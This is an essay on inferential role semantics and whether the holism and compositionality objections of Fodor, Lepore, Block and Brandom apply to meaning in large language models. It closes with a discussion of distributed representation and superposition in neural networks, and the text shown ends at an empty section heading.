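# Meaning as inferential role in language models: the objections from holism and compositionality

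## Meaning as role, and what could play a role in a language model

Role semantics, also called inferential or conceptual role semantics, is a family of theories in the philosophy of language and mind. These theories explain an expression's meaning by its connections to other expressions, above all the inferences that people draw to and from sentences containing it. Chalmers's *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (2021) traces the view to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s, and lists Ned Block, Robert Brandom, Hartry Field and Gilbert Harman among its later defenders. Its best-known critics, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, object that such meanings depend on everything else a speaker accepts, so they are unstable and no two people share them. They also object that such meanings do not combine into the meanings of phrases.

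Since 2022, several philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed role semantics as an account of meaning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If they are right, the old objections from holism and compositionality should apply to these models too. Researchers can partly test those objections by experiment in a model, because they can copy it, retrain it, and inspect every number inside it, which nobody can do with a human speaker.

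### Roles and reference

The inferential role of a word consists of all the inferences to and from sentences containing it. For example, anyone who accepts "Rex is a dog" is ready to conclude that Rex is an animal and to deny that Rex is a cat. The role of a logical word is short enough to write out. For "and", it consists of the inference from *p* and *q* separately to "*p* and *q*", and the inferences from "*p* and *q*" to *p* and to *q*. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) adds the example of Newtonian mechanics, where students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems with them, not from definitions in other terms.

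The main rival theories tie words to things in the world. On a causal theory, "dog" means dog because dogs are the typical cause of its use. But a thermostat responds reliably to its surroundings without understanding anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* argues that to grasp "red", a person must also know that red things are coloured and are not blue. Reference alone also fails to distinguish some meanings. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" name the same stuff, yet someone can sensibly accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does.

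Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example is a good argument for the rival theories. He imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there and her double here would draw the same inferences with "water", but Putnam argued that they would mean different things by it. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) responds by splitting meaning into two factors, a role inside the head and a relation of reference to things outside it. Harman keeps a single factor, a role that extends into the world through perception and action. A model that learns only from text has no perception, so on Block's account it has a better claim to the inner factor than to reference.

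### How much of the role counts

Philosophers agree that how long a speaker takes over an inference doesn't affect what a word means, but they disagree about which inferences do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) distinguishes three answers. Atomism holds that each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. Molecularism holds that a word's meaning depends on a comparatively small set of other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Holism holds that all the meanings in a language are interdependent, so that a change in one changes all the rest. Chains of connected words are easy to find, such as the one from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia".

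Much of the case for holism rests on a short argument: some of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning, and if some are, then all are, so all of them are. Atomists usually deny the first premise, and molecularists usually deny the second. Molecularists therefore need a principle for deciding which inferences are part of an expression's meaning, and the usual candidate is analyticity. An inference is analytic if meaning alone guarantees it, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown". Other inferences are synthetic, such as the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous", which depends on what brown cows are like.

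W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that no clear line separates the two kinds. He held that we test our statements against experience together, not one by one, so we could in principle give up even a sentence that looks true by definition to preserve the rest. Philosophers have since become more hopeful about the distinction, but it remains in dispute.

Block points out another difficulty, which would remain even if Quine were wrong. If only the supposedly analytic inferences define "cat", and "can probably purr" is not among them, the inferences that are left look just like the ones that define "dog".

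Full holism, though, requires both interdependence and the assumption that every difference in use makes a difference in meaning. Without that assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the facts that determine meanings could all depend on one another while the meanings stay the same. Different patterns of use could yield the same meaning, much as different sets of exam marks can yield the same grade. The distinction matters for neural networks because a little further training can alter millions of numbers at once, which may or may not alter any meanings.

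If the extra assumption holds, meanings are unstable, because any difference in belief or inference makes a difference to every meaning. That makes communication and disagreement hard to explain. The other standing objection concerns compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Philosophers use this principle to explain how people understand sentences they have never encountered, and Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles violate it.

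### What a language model contains

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes the older and simpler method of making such vectors by counting. For example, one number in the vector for "dog" might record how often "dog" occurs near "bark". Words that occur near similar words then have vectors that are close together. Since 2013, researchers have mostly used neural networks that learn the numbers by being trained to predict missing words.

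Current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that processes the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention builds a new vector for every token as a weighted sum over the tokens in its context, and more relevant tokens get larger weights. "Bank" therefore gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

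Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, including the successive vectors for "bank". During training, the network predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions with good answers, or its own outputs with people's ratings of them. No one has to supply a definition of "dog" or a rule for "and" at any stage.

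### The case for roles in language models

People disagree about whether such a system means anything by its words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it does not. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages and learns to continue them convincingly. The octopus has encountered only words, so its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it find a coconut. On this view, a model that learns from text alone is in the same position, however well it predicts text.

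Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning, which they doubt. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a pheromone that ants use. It is a stamp because of its role, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. They argue that a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter" and "payment" are related has acquired part of the meaning of each. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, and they grant that the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts.

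Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, goes much further. He argues that pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" cannot give "cat" its meaning, because the word is general and the experience is a single one. Pointing only helps people coordinate their language with the world. In his view, an expression's meaning consists in its relations to the other expressions in a whole body of text. He calls a body of text saturated when adding more text would no longer change the meanings of the words already in it. This view is openly holist, and the notion of saturation in effect assumes that meanings become stable once there is enough text. Havlík offers no way to measure whether they do.

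Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's version of role semantics to language models. Brandom starts from "material" inferences, such as the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", which speakers make directly, without a general premise about apples. Models likewise learn inferences from patterns of use, with no logical rules built in. Arai and Tsugawa also argue that training gives a model no means of telling analytic truths from synthetic ones, since "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" both arrive as text and pass through the same machinery. The premise is plainly right, but the conclusion does not follow. A network can learn to process two sorts of sentence differently without anyone having labelled them, and a pattern without exceptions leaves different traces in text from one that is merely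 common. Arai and Tsugawa concede a mismatch between Brandom's theory, which deals with whole propositions, and a network, which computes with continuous vectors.

Grindrod starts from distributional semantics, which holds that a word's distribution across a body of text can represent its meaning. He treats this as a hypothesis to test and counts the success of language models as partial support for it. His own argument that their outputs are meaningful rests instead on the models' use of words from an existing language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists distributional theories among the routes to holism. However, a word's distribution is not the same as its inferential role. "Dog" and "cat" appear in very similar contexts, but if something is a dog, it follows that it is not a cat.

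In a 2022 survey reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Doubts about role semantics in particular continue. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants for the sake of argument that models conform to the rules for "and", but still concludes that their outputs are meaningless. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether role semantics applies to these models at all, on the ground that their inferential patterns do not resemble the processing the theory describes. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as an expression's role in a model, and there are at least three candidates.

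### Behavioural, geometric and causal roles

An expression's *behavioural role* is its part in what the model does with text. Given "Rex is a dog", does the model conclude that Rex is an animal? Field's version of role semantics, from 1977, suggests an exact form for this. As Block reports it, two sentences *A* and *B* have the same role if and only if they have the same probability conditional on every other sentence *C*:

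P(*A* | *C*) = P(*B* | *C*) for every *C*.

A language model seems to fit this definition well, since it computes conditional probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence after any *C* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Harman objected that a thinker of this kind would have to keep track of about a billion conditional probabilities to handle thirty pieces of evidence. A model computes each one when needed instead of storing them all.

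Field was concerned with how strongly a person believes *A* given *C*, whereas a model's raw output measures how likely the string *A* is to come next. "Table salt dissolves" can be more likely than "sodium chloride dissolves" only because it is a more common phrase. Experimenters can get closer to belief by asking the model whether the sentence is true and comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false", but the result depends somewhat on how they word the question.

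An expression's *geometric role* is its position relative to other expressions in the space of activations, measured by how near or far their vectors lie. Piantadosi and Hill mainly mean this when they locate meaning in the relations between internal states, and they cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of the layout of colour space. Distances are convenient because researchers can compare them across models whose individual activation values have nothing in common. But they are a poor substitute for inference because they are the same in both directions, whereas we can infer that something is an animal from its being a dog, but not the reverse.

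The *causal role* of a representation is what it does inside the computation. This is the closest to Block's definition of conceptual role, which includes only the parts of a causal role that are relevant to reasoning and decision. If an inner symbol expresses "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal", then adding "Felix is a cat" should tend to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" should tend to block "Felix is a cat". In a network, researchers test for causal role by changing an activation or a weight and observing the effects downstream.

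Brandom's theory fits none of the three neatly, because it concerns the inferences that speakers *ought* to draw. Arai and Tsugawa look for these norms in the human ratings that guide fine-tuning, which would place part of the role outside the model.

The geometry of a model's activations, the causal processes inside it and its behaviour need not match. A pattern may be visible in the activations even if later layers don't use it, and two models may give the same answers by different internal routes. Studies of shared and changing meanings also differ in which of the three they examine. Comparisons between separately trained networks mostly measure geometry. Tests of whether a model can use a newly learned fact in reverse measure behaviour. Experiments that rewrite a single stored fact intervene on causes inside the network, but researchers judge the outcome by what the model then writes.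 Finding that two models arrange their concepts alike therefore doesn't show that they draw the same conclusions from "Rex is a dog".

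## Why holism threatens communication, disagreement and psychological explanation

Two people don't draw all the same conclusions from "Rex is a dog". One may infer that Rex bites, the other that Rex is friendly. If every inference counts towards meaning, they mean different things by "dog", and probably by most other words too. Holists must then explain how people can tell each other things, disagree and change their minds. Anyone who applies inferential role semantics to language models faces the same problem, though differences between models and people make some parts of it easier and others harder.

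### From role to holism

The short argument for holism is that some of an expression's inferences are part of its meaning, and if some are, all are. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its two premises.

One reason to think that some inferences count toward meaning is that reference is sometimes too coarse to capture what a person thinks. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, borrows a case from Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in Paris and learns to say "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English and says "London is not pretty", without realising that this is the city he heard about as a child. If the two names contributed only the city they stand for, Pierre would be contradicting himself, although there is nothing wrong with his logic.

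Fodor, who thinks that meaning is just reference, answers that Pierre's two beliefs differ in their inner wording and not in their meaning. Bilgrami objects that the wording can be the same. Someone may hear of a pianist named Paderewski and a politician named Paderewski and not realise that they are one man. Fodor could posit two hidden names in that person's head, but the only reason to posit them is that the person fails to draw the inferences that a single name would allow, so the explanation still depends on inferential role. The objection seems right, but it shows only that some inferences matter to what a person thinks, not how many.

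The claim that all inferences contribute to meaning if some do is much weaker. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, trace it to Quine's view that there is no principled distinction between the inferences that make up an expression's meaning and the rest. They acknowledge that this is a slippery slope argument, a kind notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions. Childhood has no exact last day, but it doesn't follow that everyone is a child or that nobody is. Similarly, the lack of a sharp line around the inferences that define "cat" doesn't show that they include the one from "cat" to "probably asleep on my bed".

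Fodor and Lepore also think the argument fails whether or not there is a principled analytic/synthetic distinction. If there is one, some inferences can count toward meaning without all of them counting. If there is none, they think compositionality rules out inferential roles as meanings altogether.

Even if we broadly accept both premises, the argument for instability also requires every difference in use to make a difference in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* give a counterexample, loosely based on Donald Davidson. Suppose a speaker's words refer to whatever would make most of her beliefs true, so all her beliefs help determine what "mug" refers to. If she stops believing that her favourite mug is in the kitchen and decides that it is in the study, the same objects still make most of her beliefs about mugs true, so the meaning of "mug" does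 not change.

Role semanticists can't adopt this solution so easily. If a word's meaning is its whole inferential role, then any difference in role is by definition a difference in meaning. Henry Jackman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism, points out that merely ruling out atomism and molecularism shows only that the facts that determine meanings depend on one another. To show that meanings are unstable, holists also need a positive theory that ties meaning very tightly to use.

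A single training step typically shifts nearly every probability that a language model computes. If meanings just are those probabilities, the step changes them all, but if meanings depend on something coarser, such as which of two answers is more probable, most steps don't change them.

### A snake and three words

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, illustrates the consequences of full holism with an example. Suppose Ann infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", and Ben does not, perhaps because he thinks the rattle is a bluff. If all inferences help determine meaning, this one is part of the inferential roles of "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous" for Ann but not for Ben, so they mean different things by all three words.

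Now Ann says "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and Ben says "No, they aren't." The sentence he rejects differs in meaning from the one she accepts, so he hasn't denied what she said.

Under holism, agreement is nearly as hard as disagreement. Suppose Ben changes his mind about the rattle and now accepts the same sentence as Ann. They will still differ about snakes or something connected to them, so the sentence will mean something different to each of them. According to Block, only perfect duplicates escape this problem.

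The difference also extends beyond those three words. Ann will infer "This is dangerous" from "Today is Tuesday and this is a rattling snake", and Ben won't, so they differ over "Tuesday" too. The same construction works for every word in English. The day of the week contributes nothing to the inference, but a holist who wants to exclude the example for that reason needs a rule for telling which inferences matter to a word's meaning, and the case for holism began from the claim that there is no such rule.

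### What instability costs

Holism most obviously threatens communication. If Ann tells Ben something that he doesn't already believe, they differ in at least that belief, so her words mean something else to him. If they share every belief, he understands her perfectly but learns nothing. *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (Brandom, 2007) extends the problem to the history of science. Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus. If his other beliefs gave "electron" a different meaning, a physicist today can't contradict him by denying that they do, and it becomes unclear in what sense physics has made progress on the question.

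Brandom takes the difficulty seriously because he accepts the holism that gives rise to it. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, attributes to him a global holism, on which all of an expression's inferential relations determine its meaning. Wanderer, in *Communication*, considers the challenge particularly strong for Brandom, who also avoids most of the usual responses to it.

Holism threatens changes of mind for the same reason it threatens disagreement, since changing one's mind is like disagreeing with one's earlier self. If holism is true, someone who used to say "Dogs are good pets" and now says "Dogs are not good pets" has changed what she means by "dog" and "pet", so there is no single proposition that she once accepted and now rejects. Fodor and Lepore add that nobody could refute a statement, because anyone who rejected it would be talking about something else. These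 objections assume that a disagreement needs one proposition that one side accepts and the other rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that John MacFarlane has questioned that assumption for other reasons, and a holist might borrow his account.

Holism also threatens our ability to draw new conclusions, though less obviously. An argument is valid only if its words keep their meanings from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose that Ann believes that rattling snakes are dangerous, hears a rattle in the grass, and concludes that the thing in the grass is dangerous. Accepting the conclusion adds to what she believes, so "dangerous" now means something slightly different from what it meant in her premise, and the argument equivocates. If she repeated the argument afterwards, it would be valid, but she would learn nothing from it. Holists have a fairly good answer. If people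 count as already believing whatever their beliefs commit them to, as Brandom suggests, then a valid inference adds no new commitment and changes no meaning. Only invalid inferences would change meanings, which is still odd but easier to accept.

Michael Dummett argued that if each word's meaning depends on the whole language, a child can't master any part of English before she has mastered all of it. The holist can reply that at every stage the child has a complete small language of her own, which keeps changing. That may be true, but no two of these languages match, so the holist still has to explain how speakers communicate.

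The last problem concerns psychological explanation. In *Holism*, Block (1998) distinguishes semantic holism, about the meanings of sentences, from mental holism, about the contents of beliefs. Mental holism threatens ordinary generalisations, such as that someone who is thirsty and believes there is a glass of water in front of her will, other things being equal, try to drink from it. This generalisation covers many people only if many people can have that belief, and according to mental holism no two people do. Other generalisations, such as "Anyone who wants *X* more than *Y*, and has to choose between them, chooses *X*", hold even if everyone fills in *X* and *Y* with contents no one else shares. Mental holism would therefore leave a good part of the theory of choice intact but undermine the prediction that thirsty people reach for water.

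Fodor and Lepore concede that these consequences don't make role semantics incoherent and that a determined believer might accept them, but few do. Most people find it obvious that they can learn that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo without changing what they mean by "elephant". Even Block, who defends a form of holism, reports widespread agreement that a view is extremely implausible if it implies that a word's meaning changes whenever any belief it expresses changes.

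### Models that answer differently

Suppose that one language model answers yes and another answers no when asked whether rattling snakes are dangerous. A researcher who marks one answer right and the other wrong assumes that both models answered the same question. Under full holism they didn't, because the two models and the researcher's answer key each use a different language.

It doesn't help much that both models received the same string of letters. "Football" is the same string in London and in Chicago.

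Field's definition of sameness of role, in terms of conditional probabilities, makes the point exact. Block notes that Field meant it for comparing sentences within one person's thought, because the probabilities are that person's own. The natural way to extend it to two models is to say that a sentence *A* has the same role in both if and only if

P₁(*A* | *C*) = P₂(*A* | *C*) for every *C*,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. Separately trained models won't pass this test, and neither will two checkpoints of one model unless the training between them did almost nothing. It also makes disagreement impossible in principle. For two models to disagree about *A*, they must give it different probabilities in at least one context, and any such difference is already a difference in what *A* means.

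The problem does not arise when a single model gives conflicting answers because of random sampling. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may say yes on one run and no on the next, even though its weights and all its conditional probabilities are the same. If those probabilities fix what its words mean, the model has used its words in the same sense both times and contradicted itself, at least if its outputs count as assertions.

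Drawing new conclusions also poses less of a threat to stable meanings in a model than in a person. When Ann accepts a conclusion, her dispositions change. A model with fixed weights can write out twenty steps of reasoning without any such change, because its weights already determine how it would respond to each longer text. If its word meanings consist in all these possible responses, they stay the same throughout the reasoning. The problem returns if meanings depend on what the model accepts at a given point in a conversation, because a new conclusion changes that.

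The problem returns anyway when a model is trained further. Engineers who correct a model's false answer about snakes want to say that the model used to believe something false and no longer does. A full holist can't say this, just as she can't say it of a person who changes their mind. She can say only that the old checkpoint accepted a sentence in one language and the new checkpoint rejects a similar-looking sentence in another.

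For research on models, holism's threat to psychological laws is probably the most serious. A team might find, for example, that models that believe their user is a child avoid technical words, and then fine-tune one of these models to improve its arithmetic. If holism is true, the team can't rerun the tests to check whether the finding still holds, because nothing in the new checkpoint counts as the belief that the user is a child. That belief got its content from its place among all the model's other beliefs, and some of those have changed. The earlier finding is therefore inapplicable to the new checkpoint rather than false of it. For the same reason, the team couldn't have pooled results from ten different models in the first place.

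Researchers could retreat to findings about wording, such as that models use shorter words after answering "yes" when asked whether the user is a child. Strings stay the same across checkpoints, so such a finding can hold for many checkpoints. But it doesn't cover models that express the same point in other words, or in French, and covering those cases is much of the reason for talking about beliefs. Conversely, if a regularity about belief keeps holding through several rounds of retraining, that is some evidence that something relevant to the belief stayed the same, though not necessarily its exact meaning. Many holists give up exact sameness of meaning and settle for similar meanings, which raises its own difficulties, while others try to keep exact sameness.

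### Meanings local to a context

In 1992 Akeel Bilgrami proposed that holism is true of what he called aggregate content, which depends on all of a person's beliefs, but not of local content, which depends only on the beliefs that matter in a particular context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with sugar. People's beliefs about sugar vary enormously, but when someone offers a guest sugar for her coffee, the only ones that matter are that it is sweet and has a certain colour, texture and taste. Host and guest very probably share those beliefs, so in that context they mean exactly the same thing by "sugar". Unlike a molecularist, Bilgrami doesn't have to pick out one set of inferences that defines the word in every context.

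The reply works well for the coffee example but less well when one person tells another something new. If the host says that this sugar comes from Mauritius, and the guest didn't know, they differ in a belief that matters in that context. Disagreement is a harder case, because by definition one party accepts a relevant sentence that the other doesn't. Bilgrami can stipulate that local content excludes whatever the parties disagree about. But their behaviour in an argument depends on those opinions, so the remaining content is not much use for explaining what they do.

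Shared mistakes cause a further problem. Suppose two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant. The belief is relevant and shared, so it helps determine what "sugar" means in that conversation, and the answer "sugar" seems to be correct, even though a lot of sugar comes from beet.

To apply Bilgrami's proposal to language models, one would need to show that a context activates only a few of a word's learned inferences, and that it activates the same few in two different models. Attention offers some support, because it gives "sugar" different vectors in conversations about coffee and chemistry. But each vector can still carry traces of everything else the model has learned about sugar. An experimenter could train a copy of a model to accept a false claim about sugar refineries, then check whether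 the copy and the original still respond alike in conversations about coffee. They are unlikely to match exactly, since retraining slightly changes so many probabilities. The experimenter would then have to decide which differences to ignore, whereas Bilgrami wanted the context to determine which inferences matter.

### Roles that a community or a norm fixes

Instability comes from tying a word's meaning to how one individual uses it. On the communal version of Brandom's reply, the inferences that a whole group endorses fix a word's meaning. Ann and Ben belong to the same group, so they mean the same thing by "snake", and one of them can be wrong about snakes.

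Defining meaning by the inferences a group endorses requires a way to identify those inferences, perhaps as those of the majority or of the experts, and a way to tell where one group ends and another begins. Meanings would also be stable only at a single time. Experts change their minds about something every day, and if inferential roles are holistic, each change affects the whole language. People could then disagree with their contemporaries but not, strictly, with anyone from last year. Block can't use this approach because he wants a theory of meaning that serves individual psychology.

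The communal reply works for a model only if there is a fact about which community the model belongs to. The candidates include the people who wrote its training text, those who rated its answers and those who now use it. These groups may well differ over a word like "significant", which has a technical sense in statistics and a looser one elsewhere. If we could settle which community counts, two models trained to write English would share meanings however different their weights were. This fits Grindrod's argument that models' outputs are meaningful because the models use words from an existing language.

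Brandom himself emphasizes norms, that is, the inferences people should make rather than the ones they do make. He compares using a word to playing a counter in a game, where a move can oblige a player to do things she hasn't thought of. Anyone who calls a coin copper has committed herself to its melting at 1083.4°C, whether or not she knows this. Two people with different beliefs about copper can therefore bind themselves by the same norm. They apply the same *concept* even though their *conceptions* of copper differ. Disagreement and change of mind make sense again, because the facts about copper, rather than people's opinions, determine what follows from "this is copper".

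It is difficult to say which correct inferences count toward meaning. If every inference that preserves truth counts, then so does the inference from "This is gold" to "This costs more per ounce than platinum" whenever gold is the more expensive metal. A change in the price of gold would then change the meaning of "gold", and someone who read "Susan loves gold" in an old letter would need to know the prices at the time to understand it.

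Sellars excluded such cases by counting only inferences that would still hold if circumstances were different. Brandom thinks this is workable, although he doesn't rely on it. The inference from "copper" to "melts at 1083.4°C" counts, because a nickel coin would melt at that temperature if it were copper. Even if all the coins in my pocket happen to be copper, the inference from "in my pocket" to "copper" doesn't count, because putting a nickel coin there wouldn't make it copper.

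Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, reply that this test counts too many inferences as part of a word's meaning. From "The train is scheduled to arrive at six" one may infer that it would have arrived by now if it had been on time, but nobody thinks this inference defines "train". They also object that, on Brandom's view, each newly discovered law of nature changes our concepts, which he openly accepts. They say the people who discovered the specific gravity of water surely discovered something about water, not about something else. Brandom replies that a theory of meaning needn't respect everyday talk, just as physics needn't agree that stone floors are colder than wooden ones. That is a fair general point, but his theory was supposed to make sense of scientific progress, and the everyday view that people learned more about the same substance seems worth keeping.

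If the norms for "copper" bind a language model, then a model that gives the melting point as 900°C is wrong about copper rather than right about something else, and two models that give different figures disagree. But the norms bind a model only if it counts as undertaking commitments and answering for them. Models do respond to challenges, and often withdraw a claim when a user objects, but the withdrawal usually lasts only as long as the conversation unless the system has a memory or engineers retrain the model. It is hard to say whether this is enough, and Brandom's theory, which he built with human speakers in mind, doesn't obviously settle it. Even if it is enough, the reply doesn't rescue findings about what models with a certain belief will do, because those findings depend on the inferences a model is disposed to draw, and these belong to its conception of copper rather than to the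 concept.

Brandom has another answer, which questions what it takes to share a meaning. He denies that a speaker communicates by copying something in her own head into someone else's. Suppose a hunter points at an animal, says "That's a deer", and raises his gun, while his companion can see that it is a horse. She understands him if she can work out what follows from the remark given his beliefs, which is that he will shoot, and given her own, which is that he will hit a horse. Brandom compares the two of them to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who dance one dance by making different movements.

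Fodor and Lepore are scornful of Brandom's attempt to explain communication through interpretation. They call it a truism that to understand people is to understand what they tell you. They also argue that his explanation is circular, because any account of communication has to assume that speaker and hearer share a language. The truism is a weak objection, since Brandom is trying to explain what understanding consists in. The charge of circularity is more serious, because a hunter's companion can work out what he is committed to only if she already knows what he means by "deer".

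Brandom's reply is the easiest of these to test on a model, because it doesn't require two models to have anything identical inside them. An experimenter could tell a model the hunter's story and ask both what he will do and what will happen. A model that answers both questions correctly across many stories has the skill Brandom describes. Two models with that skill could communicate in his sense even if no word had quite the same role in both.

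### Narrow and wide meaning

Block confines holism to narrow meaning, the inner of his two factors. People can still share wide meaning, which involves reference and truth conditions. When someone first asserts and then denies "Toads cause warts", the narrow meaning changes, but she denies what she asserted, because both sentences are about toads and warts. Likewise, a radio announcer can tell everyone which horse won the Kentucky Derby, however differently they think about horses. Fodor and Lepore ask why the two factors should go together, and why something couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four. Block's reply also requires a model's words to refer, which Bender and Koller deny of a model that has learned only from text. If they are wrong, two such models that answer the snake question differently do disagree, but if they are right, the models have no wide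 meaning to share and so no disagreement. Laws about what models with a given belief will do are harder to defend, because Block explains behaviour mainly by narrow meaning, which no two checkpoints share. He does allow that some explanations of behaviour use wide content, so a law that held across checkpoints would have to be of that kind.

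## Storage across many weights and dependence among meanings are different things

A language model has no separate entry for "dog". What it has learned about dogs is spread across billions of weights, and it uses many of the same weights for cats, salt and sonnets. This shared storage doesn't show that the meanings depend on one another, so we can't settle the argument over holism just by looking at how a network stores what it has learned.

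Distributed representation and holism are separate claims. The first is about vehicles, the philosophical term for whatever carries a content, such as the ink of a printed word or a pattern of activation in a network. Representation is distributed if each content uses many units and each unit serves many contents. Holism is about the contents themselves, and about what makes a vehicle mean dog instead of something else. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over distant addresses in a computer's memory without changing what the sentence means.

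Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, advises anyone who finds content in a connectionist system (a neural network) to state explicitly what kind of entity carries it. Candidates as different as a weight, the activation of one unit and a pattern across thousands of units are possible.

### Four combinations

Storage and content can vary independently, so there are four possible combinations.

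| | Atomist content | Holist content |
|---|---|---|
| **Local storage** | One unit per concept, which means whatever typically makes it fire | One node per concept, which means what it does because of its links |
| **Distributed storage** | A pattern over many units, which means whatever typically causes it | A pattern over many units, which means what it does because of its place among other patterns |

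A machine with one unit for dogs and another for salt, each of which means whatever typically makes it fire, would have local storage and atomist content. The dog unit would keep its meaning if someone removed the salt unit.

A semantic network, of the kind the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed around 1970, also stores each item in one place. It has a node for each concept, and labelled links join "cat" to "fur" and "paws". If a node's meaning consists in its links, deleting the link between "cat" and "paws" slightly changes the meaning of "cat" and of every node whose meaning depends on "cat", even though the rest of the network stays the same. Meanings can therefore be thoroughly interdependent without distributed storage.

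The opposite combination, distributed storage without dependence among meanings, is just as easy to construct. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how researchers train a classifier to distinguish the activity that pictures of cats cause in a network from the activity that other pictures cause. If the classifier succeeds, a pattern over many units carries information about cats. On a causal theory, the pattern means cat, and it would mean cat even if no other pattern in the network meant anything. In a model that learns only from text, the nearest causes are words rather than cats, but this is a difficulty for causal theories in general and would remain even if a single unit carried the information.

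Word vectors are the usual example of distributed storage with holist content. Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that the vectors differ each time a network is trained from new random starting values. A single vector therefore means nothing outside its own model, and only its position relative to the other vectors matters.

Musil's main example is word2vec, a 2013 program that comes in two versions. One learns by predicting a word's neighbours from the word, and Musil classes it as holist. The other learns by predicting the word from its neighbours, and Musil classes it as atomist. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses the second version to illustrate holism. Grindrod is probably right, because both versions adjust the vectors for a word and for its context together. Both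 versions represent each word by a few hundred numbers, and the dispute is about what gives those numbers their meaning, not about how they are stored.

### Three features in two units

Contents can share all their units and still be separately readable. Suppose that a network has only two units and has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it mentions dogs, salt or bridges. With one unit per feature, it would have to ignore one of them. Instead, we can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

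dog = (0.71, 0.71)  salt = (−0.97, 0.26)  bridge = (0.26, −0.97)

Each vector has length 1 and uses both units. The network stores a feature by adding that feature's vector to its activations. It reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's vector and adding up the results.

If only dog is active, the activations are (0.71, 0.71). Reading dog gives 1. Reading salt gives 0.71 × (−0.97) + 0.71 × 0.26, which is about −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, and reading bridge gives the same. A threshold at zero turns negative numbers into zero, which removes this interference and leaves 1 for dog and 0 for salt and bridge, exactly what the network stored.

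The method works less well when features occur together. If dog and salt are both active at full strength, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If dog is at full strength and salt is at 0.4, the reading for salt is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the threshold deletes it. If all three are active at full strength, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0. So the features need to be sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each occurs independently in 5% of texts, two or more occur together in fewer than 1%.

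Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks discover such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then recover it, using the formula

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, *b* is a list of adjustable constants and ReLU is the threshold at zero. When they gave the network five features and two dimensions, and the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and active only 5% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively,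 and the network learned slightly negative values of *b* to cut off the noise. A network without the threshold never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Much of the later work has tried to find out by looking for such directions in language models.

### Looking for features in real models

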